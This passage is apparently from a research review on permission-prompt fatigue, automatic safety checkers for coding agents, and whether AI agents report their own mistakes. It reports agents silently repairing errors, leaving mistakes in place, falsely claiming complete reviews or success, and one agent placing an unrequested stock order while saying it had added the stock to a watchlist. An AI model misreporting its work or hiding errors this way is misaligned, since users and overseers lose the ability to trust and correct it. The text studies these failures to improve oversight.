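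Anthropic also tested carelessness more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no files of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than developers at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. The decline during a session is more informative than the low average, but testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

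Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, questioned 16 people before a user study. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. But in the study, the same people chose that option in only 13 per cent of their decisions with ordinary prompts. They may have exaggerated earlier, or taken more care during the study because researchers were watching.

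*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which 48 per cent of 107 practitioners believed they read prompts carefully. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 34 per cent said they skimmed prompts, while 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully seem only slightly less likely to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent did this, compared with 43 per cent of those who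 didn't know of any. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts.

Zhong and colleagues looked at what can follow. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the command's effects clear. (A few reports involved both.)

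These numbers don't measure how often prompts fail, because people rarely post when nothing goes wrong. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm, and faults in the software around the model contributed to 218. The 80 cases do show that people who find prompts too frequent may turn them all off, including the one they needed, a risk that the interruption models leave out.

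### How often users and agents interrupt each other

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.

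Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, though people who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it before their 750th session. Users who approve actions by hand can also object by refusing a permission prompt, so they have less need to interrupt the agent.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, provide independent figures from developers who agreed to publish their sessions with coding agents. For Claude Code, they found:

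| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Agent stops to ask for clarification | 3.0–3.2% of turns |
| User interrupts the agent | 3.5–5.2% of turns |
| User corrects, rejects or reports a failure in the agent's work | About 46% of prompts |
| User does either of the last two | 50.2% of prompts |

Here a "prompt" is a message from the user to the agent. The ranges cover sessions in which the agent wrote none, some or nearly all of the code. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, and a language model identified the corrections, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

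They also conflict with Anthropic's data, in which Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising. It may arise partly because the two groups counted different things as stops. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes offering a choice of approaches (35 per cent), gathering test results (21 per cent) and requesting passwords or other access (12 per cent).

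In the SWE-chat data, users correct the agent about 15 times for every clarifying question it asks. Clarifying questions couldn't have prevented all of those corrections, because many concern code that didn't work. But in Anthropic's data, the most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The agent could sometimes have asked for that context first.

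Permission prompts mostly concern decisions that users have already delegated. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but 20 per cent of those about how to do it, such as which command to run. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Developers are therefore often interrupted about commands they will almost certainly approve, and seldom about the choices they want to make.

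### The falling value of repeated prompts

The one-shot models treat interruptions as independent, and Priorities assumed that a user would read each alert. If people stop reading, the value of an alert has to include the chance that they read it. Let *v* be its value if the user reads it, *r* the probability that they do, and *c* the cost of the interruption:

net value = *r* × *v* − *c*

If an alert is worth $10 to a user who reads it, and *r* is the probability that the user reads it, the alert's expected value is $9 when *r* is 0.9. If the interruption costs $3, the system should send it. When *r* is 0.2, the expected value is $2, so sending the same alert loses $1 on average, even if the user's situation is the same.

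Each prompt also makes the user less likely to read the next. Suppose the user reads the first with probability 0.9 and each prompt reduces the chance for the next one by 3 per cent:

| Earlier prompts | Chance of reading the alert | Value of the $10 alert | Value minus $3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | $9.00 | +$6.00 |
| 10 | 0.66 | $6.64 | +$3.64 |
| 30 | 0.36 | $3.61 | +$0.61 |
| 50 | 0.20 | $1.96 | −$1.04 |

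Suppose the agent sends 30 routine prompts before the important one, and each seems worth 10 cents more than it costs. A system that evaluates them separately will send them all and count a gain of $3.00. But the routine prompts also reduce the value of the important one from $9.00 to $3.61, a loss of $5.39, so the user would have been better off without them.

A system should therefore send a prompt only if its net value exceeds the amount by which it reduces the value of later prompts. Bundling alerts or capping the number of questions limits this loss without requiring the system to calculate it.

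The 3 per cent decline is invented, and the actual decline would be hard to estimate. Anthropic's figures of 17 and 5 per cent measure whether people refused a dangerous command, which requires understanding the command as well as reading it. The figures also don't show whether attention recovers overnight or after a prompt that turns out to matter.

Fatigue can distort the other estimates too. A system that learned its user's preferences from past approvals would estimate that the user wants almost every action. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

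### Automatic approval

Anthropic responded by removing most of the prompts. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explains that users couldn't start a large task and walk away because the agent would soon stop for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that people stop paying attention to what they approve, and that some avoid the prompts by turning off permission checks. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with those checks off.

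In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks risky actions in the user's place. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. If the second model blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

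The checker blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

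A checker can recognise a dangerous command but may be unable to tell what the user wanted. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions containing 291 actions that exceeded the user's earlier permissions, such as deleting a folder in a different project. Auto mode stopped six of these actions. The researchers point out that it checks whether an action is risky in itself, not whether the user has consented to it. Removing permission prompts therefore removes some questions that only the user could answer.

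### Can better prompts restore attention?

Another explanation for approval fatigue is that people ignore prompts because the prompts contain so little worth reading. Salerno and colleagues' survey provides some support for this. In it, 77 per cent of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. The chance that someone reads a prompt evidently depends on its content as well as on how many prompts came before it.

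Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the content directly. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request shows that it contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four prompt designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

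| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median seconds | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 | 31.6 |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 | 43.0 |

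Better information clearly improved decisions, but it is less certain whether organising it around the consequence helped further. After adjustment, that design led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

The best prompt also took about 17 seconds longer than the short one. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so this adds less than two minutes of reading for each unsafe approval avoided. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe, it would add about an hour and a half. Even this estimate assumes that people would read the three-hundredth prompt as carefully as the first. The volunteers had little chance to get bored, because each made only 12 decisions and unsafe requests were frequent. The study therefore shows that better content helps people who are paying attention, but it doesn't show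 that better content regains the attention of people who have stopped.

Changing the options in a prompt can also reduce the number of prompts. Li and colleagues offered people narrower standing permissions, such as letting the agent search one folder rather than everything the search tool could reach. Participants chose a standing permission in 46 per cent of decisions, against 13 per cent when the only one available covered the whole tool. Their earlier answers then covered 42 per cent of the agent's actions without another prompt. Participants also found this version less disruptive, though the comparison didn't measure how many harmful actions they would approve over weeks of use.

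In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules they had written in advance blocked less overreach than either individual prompts or automated review. Salerno and colleagues note that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to prompts.

Zhong and colleagues propose keeping prompts for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. The agent's other changes are held in a separate layer until the user reviews them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, their system needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual success rate of 99 per cent. The final review shows which files actually changed, so the user no longer has to predict the effects of a command.

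But people may tire of final reviews as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned to trust code that deserved it, but a reviewer who has approved hundreds of changes may well check the next one less closely.

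## SecondChance: what agents tell users after an error

A user who no longer reads every prompt or checks every change depends on the agent to report its own mistakes. A mistake here is a wrong action by the agent that has changed something the user cares about, such as saving the address under the wrong customer. The agent can disclose the mistake to the user or fix it without ever mentioning it, which is a silent repair. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested which of these agents do. None of the 12 earlier benchmarks it reviewed fully scores whether an agent tells the user about its error.

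### How the benchmark works

Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted 487 tasks in three simulated settings. In the first, the agent serves a telecom or banking customer played by another language model. In the second, it carries out a fixed script of requests. In the third, it does errands across personal apps such as email and payments. Only the first setting has a user who can reply.

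The models made their errors naturally. Software compared their changes to stored data with reference solutions, and the researchers selected 129 errors by a fixed procedure. For each one they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the conversation and the data as they stood just after the error. Different models could then resume from exactly the same mistake, with one of four levels of help:

| Level of help | What the agent learns |
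|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing |
| Notified | An earlier action was a mistake |
| Localized | Which action it was |
| Plan-assisted | What the action changed, how to undo it if there is a known way, and when to involve the user |

The ten open-weight models ran on all 129 checkpoints, and two OpenAI models ran on the 75 outside the personal apps. Each model ran once per checkpoint at each level of help, for a total of 5,760 runs.

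### One checkpoint, step by step

In one telecom case, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. The command worked, so the tool returned a success message, and nothing signalled a problem. A new model then received the whole conversation and continued it as if it had made the mistake itself. The simulated customer replied to its next message.

Without help, the model had to notice that the line was wrong. At the second level, it also read one sentence saying that an earlier action in the conversation was a mistake. The third level identified the mistake as the roaming command in message 50. The plan also included what the command had changed, a tested way to reverse it, and an instruction to explain the error and ask before correcting it.

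When GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, had only the location, it fixed the error and then told the customer. This took 14 agent calls (requests to the model for its next step). With the plan, it asked the customer first, which took 18 calls.

### What counts as recovery

A complete recovery in customer service requires the agent to reverse the error, leave other protected data alone, finish the task, follow company policy and make no false claims. The agent must also tell the user about the error, before or after the repair. It may ask permission first but doesn't have to, because the repair restores the user's own data and asking takes an extra turn.

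Few customers would refuse to have roaming switched off on the wrong line, so an agent gains little by asking before it makes that repair. Dokme and colleagues don't require the agent to ask, but they do require a report, however much it distracts the user. They give the same credit whether the agent reports immediately or at the end, so the benchmark can't show whether agents choose a good moment. Their reason for not requiring a question is weaker when the repair has consequences of its own, for example if rebooking a wrongly cancelled flight now costs more.

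The other two settings have no user to tell, so a silent repair counts as complete there. The overall recovery rates combine settings with and without a user.

### How often agents recovered

| Level of help | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notified | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
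| Localized | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Plan-assisted | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best, recovering completely in 16 per cent of its unaided runs and 27 per cent of its runs with a plan. Telling most models that there was an error, or even where it was, made little difference.

These rates are low partly because some of the errors can't be fixed. SecondChance demonstrates a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proves that 15 have none, and leaves open whether the other 57 can be fixed. On the 37 fixable errors that GPT-6.1-sol faced, it completed 54 per cent of recoveries with a plan.

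An agent can also finish the user's task without correcting its own mistake, and a user who checked only the result they asked for would not notice. In the personal apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the mistake in place, including some that left a duplicate payment. In a supplementary test on 18 telecom checkpoints, the older GPT-5.5 completed the task in 36 of 54 unaided runs without correcting any errors.

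### Who told the customer

On the same 18 checkpoints, which all have a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74 per cent of its main-study runs without a plan. No other model did so in more than 6 per cent. The others didn't report the error even when they had information showing which action was wrong, so failing to notice it can't fully explain the low rates.

With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol's rate of telling the customer about the error rose to 89 per cent, and five other models did so in 61 to 67 per cent of runs. A standing instruction to report every mistake might therefore lead agents to disclose many of the errors they now leave unmentioned. Dokme and colleagues didn't test such an instruction on its own, and their plans also explained the error, which makes it easier to report.

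Models that report an error don't always fix it. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, told the customer about the error in 61 per cent of its plan-assisted runs but corrected nothing. In 26 per cent it made further changes to the affected line, such as buying data for it. The report is still useful to a customer who can ask someone else to fix the error.

The gap between GPT-6.1-sol and the rest is too large to come from a few misjudged conversations, but it may not be a good guide to how other leading models behave. Most of the other 11 models are small or old, and none is a Claude or Gemini model. GPT-6.1-sol was also never tested on its own mistakes, because all the errors came from the ten open-weight models. It might be more or less likely to report an error it had made itself.

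Another language model, Qwen3-235B, decided whether each agent had told the customer about the error and had to quote the message as evidence. No human checked this measure, but two of the researchers answered related questions about ten conversations, including whether the agent explained the error before correcting it. They agreed with the AI on all 60 answers, which is encouraging, though ten conversations is a small sample.

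### Asking before the repair

An appendix applies a stricter, consent-first rule, under which the agent must explain the error and get the user's explicit agreement before it makes the repair. The effect on GPT-6.1-sol is clearest in the supplementary test, which ran each of the 18 telecom checkpoints three times:

| Level of help | Complete recoveries out of 54 | Complete under the consent-first rule |
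|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20 | 9 |
| Notified | 27 | 7 |
| Localized | 32 | 2 |
| Plan-assisted | 44 | 43 |

Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol asked less often when it was given more information about the error. The added detail may have made the right repair clearer, or the model may have treated the notice as permission to go ahead. The plan's instruction to ask first changed the model's behaviour almost completely.

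In the main study, the model's complete recoveries in customer service took a median of 15 agent calls with a plan and 11 without one. Dokme and colleagues attribute the difference to asking. But the plan also let the model recover from errors it otherwise missed, and these may have needed more work. In the roaming case, the error was the same with and without a plan, and the difference was also four calls, but this is only one case.

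Agent calls measure the agent's work, but they are a poor guide to how much the question would inconvenience a real customer, who may be busy or slow to answer.

### Repairs that don't last and errors that can't be undone

In 18 of the 168 plan-assisted runs where the agent corrected the error, it later undid the correction at least once. In a separate control, the researchers' software made the repair before the agent resumed, and agents still undid it in 20 of 180 runs. If an agent reports a repair immediately, the report may therefore be wrong by the end of the task.

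For other errors, a report comes too late to help with the repair. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs from the scripted setting step by step. Nine errors became irreversible as soon as the agent made them, 14 were still fixable at the end, and the other seven were unclear. Only a check or a question before the action could have prevented those nine errors.

In one of the nine, the user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp shares to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading software can cancel an order but can't delete the record of it, so the researchers class the error as impossible to fix. Under this strict standard, the benchmark would count the error as uncorrected even if the agent cancelled the order and told the user what had happened, which would probably satisfy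 most users.

### How often agents recover by themselves

Agents recover far more often from smaller slips. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors. Two language models identified the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help:

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
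|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent recovered from | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recover | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The kind of error probably explains much of the contrast with SecondChance. In one web run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and soon reopened the airline's site. The screen showed that something was wrong, and the slip changed nothing the user cared about. By contrast, when an agent turns on roaming for the wrong line, it gets a success message and leaves a lasting change.

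A monitor that detects an error could therefore wait a few steps before alerting anyone, but the case for waiting weakens quickly. On desktop tasks, agents recovered from about 27 per cent of errors within two steps, which was half of all recoveries. If an agent hasn't recovered by then, its chance of ever recovering falls from 55 to about 38 per cent. On web tasks, the chance falls from 33 to about 20 per cent after three steps without recovery.

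Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the model, it identified 59 to 75 per cent of the errors that the agent never fixed. The researchers didn't test whether intervening at those points improved the outcome.

An agent can recover from an error without noticing it, and then it has nothing to report. In 172 of the 725 cases, nearly a quarter, the agent showed no sign of having recognised the error and got past it by carrying on with the task. For example, an agent might switch repeatedly between two product pages and eventually pick the right product.

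### Whether agents know how well they have done

Agents also misjudge whether their finished work is correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct:

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | Chance that a correct solution gets a higher estimate than a wrong one |
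|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column matters most for disclosure. A coin toss would score 50 per cent there, so the estimates barely separate good work from bad. A designer could correct for overconfidence by scaling every estimate down, but that would not improve the separation. An agent that warned its user whenever its confidence was low would warn about nearly as many correct solutions as wrong ones. Barkan and colleagues had already found overconfidence in 2025, when they asked models to predict their success at coding tasks.

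When the reviewer was told to look for bugs, the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of 70 per cent or more fell from 72 to 45 per cent. However, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for correct and incorrect solutions, so it became more cautious without getting better at finding failures. The other two models seemed to improve slightly, though the sample was too small to be sure.

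Results for simulated physical tasks are mixed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that eight models judged their work more accurately after a task than before it, but still generally overestimated how much they had completed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents controlled robots and could check the outcome with cameras and contact sensors, three configurations were right in 54 of 55, 36 of 37 and 30 of 34 of their claims of success. Agents may judge their work accurately when the result is easy to observe.

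But agents also make false reports when they already have the evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and explain what their review had covered. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The agent claimed that the review was complete in 53 per cent of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 27 per cent, and admitted it in 20 per cent. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. Still, the agent's own record showed which files it had opened, so reporting the gap required no difficult judgement.

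False claims of success may be rarer when the user can check. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined failed customer-service runs and found that the agent claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of the airline and retail cases but only 3 per cent of the telecom ones, where the simulated customer could inspect the phone. SecondChance's disclosure rates come entirely from telecom tasks, and agents might be less open with customers who cannot check.

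Advani also found that AI judges were poor at spotting false claims of success, because confident closing messages misled them. This is less of a problem for Dokme and colleagues, because they used software to check whether the agent had corrected the error and used the AI judge only to look for a statement in the conversation.

The same problem occurs in real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from the SWE-chat sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, and found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of cases, where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. A false report can therefore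 take more of the user's attention than an honest one.

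## The models applied to an agent's own mistake

None of the earlier systems had to decide whether to report an error of its own. The table compares them with an agent that does:

| Case | Who has the information | What delay costs | Can the user be absent? | Whose estimates count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LookOut | The user knows whether they want the calendar | Very little | No, they are reading the message | A classifier's, with utilities the user can change |
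| Priorities | The program knows a message has arrived | A loss per minute until the user checks their mail | Yes, but they will look eventually | A classifier's, with the user's prices |
| Friday | The user knows whether they will make the meeting | Colleagues' time, at a rising rate | Yes, for hours | The designers' |
| Agents that ask questions | The user knows what they meant | Work based on a wrong guess | Yes, though simulated users always replied | The language model's, with rewards set by researchers |
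| Permission prompts | The agent knows the command, and the user knows what they allowed | The agent's time while it waits | Yes | The user's, or a second model's |
| An own mistake | The agent knows what it did, and the user may know how to put it right | Harm that can grow as later work builds on the error | Yes, and they may never look | Those of the agent that made the mistake |

Priorities is the closest match to the case of an agent's own mistake, because it also had information that its user lacked. But its users would have seen each message eventually, and the program had not written the messages it judged.

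### Why a mistake is not like a message

Priorities multiplied the loss per minute by the time until the user would next check their mail. When an agent puts an address under the wrong customer and the software reports success, the user may never check the record. There is then no finite wait to multiply by, so a designer has to estimate the total harm instead.

The most serious mistakes may be the least likely to be noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts and showed scenarios based on them to 73 experienced users of agents. The users thought the failures they judged most severe were also the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than other people did, but anyone who had missed a failure could not have reported experiencing it.

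*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one, a coding agent from Lovable reversed the logic of a login check, so the check admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications were released with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Incident databases leave out mistakes that nobody found.

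Harm can also accelerate as an agent works. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 language models on long editing jobs in 52 fields, from coding to music notation. After 20 interactions, three leading models of the time had corrupted a quarter of the content on average, through occasional severe errors that gave no warning. Newer models may do better, but a fixed loss per minute describes this kind of damage poorly.

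Finally, the agent has to judge its own repair. If it misunderstood which Berg had moved, it may check the corrected record against the same misunderstanding and find nothing wrong. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that language models tend to rate an action they have just taken as more correct and less risky than the same action presented in a new conversation.

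### Four ways to handle a repair

Suppose an agent has noticed its mistake and can attempt a repair that will succeed with probability *q*. It can repair the error silently, repair it and add a line to its summary at the next pause, repair it and interrupt the user at once, or ask the user before doing anything. The following costs are invented and could be in any unit:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
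| The repair fails and nobody ever tells the user | 200 |
| The repair fails and the agent tells the user at once | 40 |
| The repair fails and the agent tells the user at the next pause | 40 + *d* |
| A line in the summary | 0.2 |
| An interruption | 3 |
| Asking first, including the wait for a reply | 7 |

Here *d* is the extra harm from learning of a failed repair later. Asking first raises the chance of success to 0.97, because the user can say what the record should contain. If the repair still fails, the user knows at once. The expected costs are

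silent repair: (1 − *q*) × 200

repair, then report at the next pause: 0.2 + (1 − *q*) × (40 + *d*)

repair, then interrupt at once: 3 + (1 − *q*) × 40

ask first: 7 + 0.03 × 40 = 8.2

If delay does little harm, say *d* = 10, the results are:

| Chance that the repair succeeds | Silent repair | Report at next pause | Interrupt at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | **0.20** | 0.25 | 3.04 | 8.20 |
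| 0.99 | 2.00 | **0.70** | 3.40 | 8.20 |
| 0.9 | 20.00 | **5.20** | 7.00 | 8.20 |
| 0.8 | 40.00 | 10.20 | 11.00 | **8.20** |

Silence and a report at the pause are equally good when 150 × (1 − *q*) = 0.2, which gives a *q* of about 0.9987. Silence is best only if the repair fails less than once in 750 attempts. For lower values of *q*, the agent should report at the pause until *q* falls to 0.84, where 0.2 + 50 × (1 − *q*) reaches 8.2 and asking first becomes better.

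Few repairs by current agents are likely to be that reliable. In the personal-app tasks that Dokme and colleagues used, agents with a repair plan corrected 25 errors but damaged other protected data in four of those runs. That rate is far higher than one failure in 750, though it doesn't measure *q* directly.

An agent may still believe its repair is that good. If it puts *q* at 0.999 when the true value is 0.9, it calculates an expected loss of 0.20 for silence and 0.25 for a report, so it says nothing. The actual expected losses are 20 for silence and 5.2 for a report. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but its wrong value for *q* leads it to choose the option with almost four times the expected loss for the user.

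### When delay does more harm

With *d* = 10, interrupting the user at once is never the best option, whatever the value of *q*. An immediate message causes a loss 2.8 greater than a line in the summary does, and it saves 10 only if the repair has failed. It is therefore better than the summary only when the chance of failure exceeds 28 per cent, and at that level of risk the agent should ask first.

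Now suppose the wrong address belongs to a parcel that leaves in an hour, and *d* is 60. With *q* at 0.9, a report at the next pause costs 10.2, asking first 8.2, and an immediate interruption 7. The agent should repair the record and interrupt. This remains the best choice for any *q* between 0.87 and about 0.95. More generally, an immediate report is better than a later one when

(1 − *q*) × *d* > 2.8

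The left side is the value of an alert, as in Priorities, and the right side is the extra cost of the interruption. The formula gives an immediate report no value if the repair worked. This is too simple when the mistake has already had effects elsewhere. For example, if the wrong Berg has received a confirmation email, the user may want to know right away even though the record is correct again.

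The agent can also reduce *d* by halting the work that depends on the doubtful record. Suppose holding the parcel until the user reads the summary costs 1.5 and lowers *d* from 60 to 10. If *q* is 0.9, halting and reporting at the pause costs 5.2 + 1.5 = 6.7, slightly less than interrupting. The agent can continue with the other records in the meantime.

Some mistakes can't be repaired. Wang and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that was clearing one project's cache when it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Here *q* is zero even if the agent asks first. With *d* = 10, the cost is 43 for interrupting, 47 for asking and 50.2 for waiting for the pause. Asking how to repair the damage only delays telling the user about it.

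### What a report teaches the user

The calculation so far covers only the current mistake, but a report also gives the user evidence about how much to rely on the agent in future. That evidence can be worth much more than the attention it takes to read the line in the summary.

A user who thinks their agent is probably careful might give an 80 per cent chance that it leaves a harmful mistake in one job out of 100, and a 20 per cent chance that it leaves one in one job out of 10. An undiscovered mistake costs 200 and checking a job costs 8. The expected loss from not checking is 5.6 per job, so the user doesn't check.

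Then the agent reports a mistake. If a careless agent has ten times as many mistakes to report as a careful one, Bayes' rule raises the chance that this agent is careless to 71 per cent. The expected loss from not checking rises to about 14.9 per job, so checking now saves the user about 6.9 per job. That comes to 69 over the next ten jobs, compared with 0.2 for the line. The report would be worth making even if the repair were certain to succeed.

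The evidence can also be misleading. If the agent is actually careful, the user will waste 6 per job on unnecessary checks until a run of good work reassures them. Checking is still the better choice given what the user knows now.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people judge an assistant's reliability with and without such evidence. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one:

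| | Always-right assistant persuaded people | Always-wrong assistant persuaded people |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants saw no answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people were no better at resisting the assistant that was always wrong. Their reliance generally started high and fell only when they had evidence of errors. If an agent silently repairs every mistake, its users don't get that evidence.

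However, the researchers' feedback was complete and came from outside, whereas an agent can report only the mistakes it notices. A user who is told of two mistakes in 100 jobs may take the error rate to be 2 per cent, although that figure includes only the mistakes the agent caught. An agent that reports its mistakes may also look worse than one that makes just as many and hides them.

An agent's report of its mistake is more useful when it explains the cause. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research in which feedback about a system's limits and typical errors helped people avoid relying on it too much or too little. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 106 papers and concluded that users can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. If the agent reports "I confused two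 customers with the same surname" instead of "I corrected an error", the user knows which other records to check.

### Admissions, apologies and trust

A designer might worry that honest reports of an agent's mistakes will drive users away, and there is some basis for this. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice and found that a single error sharply reduced their trust in the AI adviser. Explaining the error restored that trust, and there was some evidence that it rose above its starting level. The recovered trust is good for the adviser's reputation but not necessarily for the client, because explaining an error doesn't make the next piece of advice more accurate.

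If the user will learn of the error anyway, it seems better for the agent to tell them. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted with a social chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. People whose chatbot later corrected itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 when an expert chatbot made the correction and 4.76 when a web page did. The three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. Every participant received a correction, so the experiment can't show how a chatbot that admits an error compares with one whose error nobody discovers.

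In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that sometimes misplaced a piece, failed to grip one, or froze for 15 seconds. The robot then carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the error and apologised. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot more if it made either kind of admission. The study detected no difference in trust between the two kinds, although the robot also fixed these errors when it named them and left them to the participant when it was vague. After a freeze, which needed no fixing, an admission had no clear effect on trust.

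Asking permission before correcting a mistake may not help trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for approval. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) similarly concludes that students keep using the system when it admits a mistake and corrects it, whereas an admission alone leaves them to make the correction.

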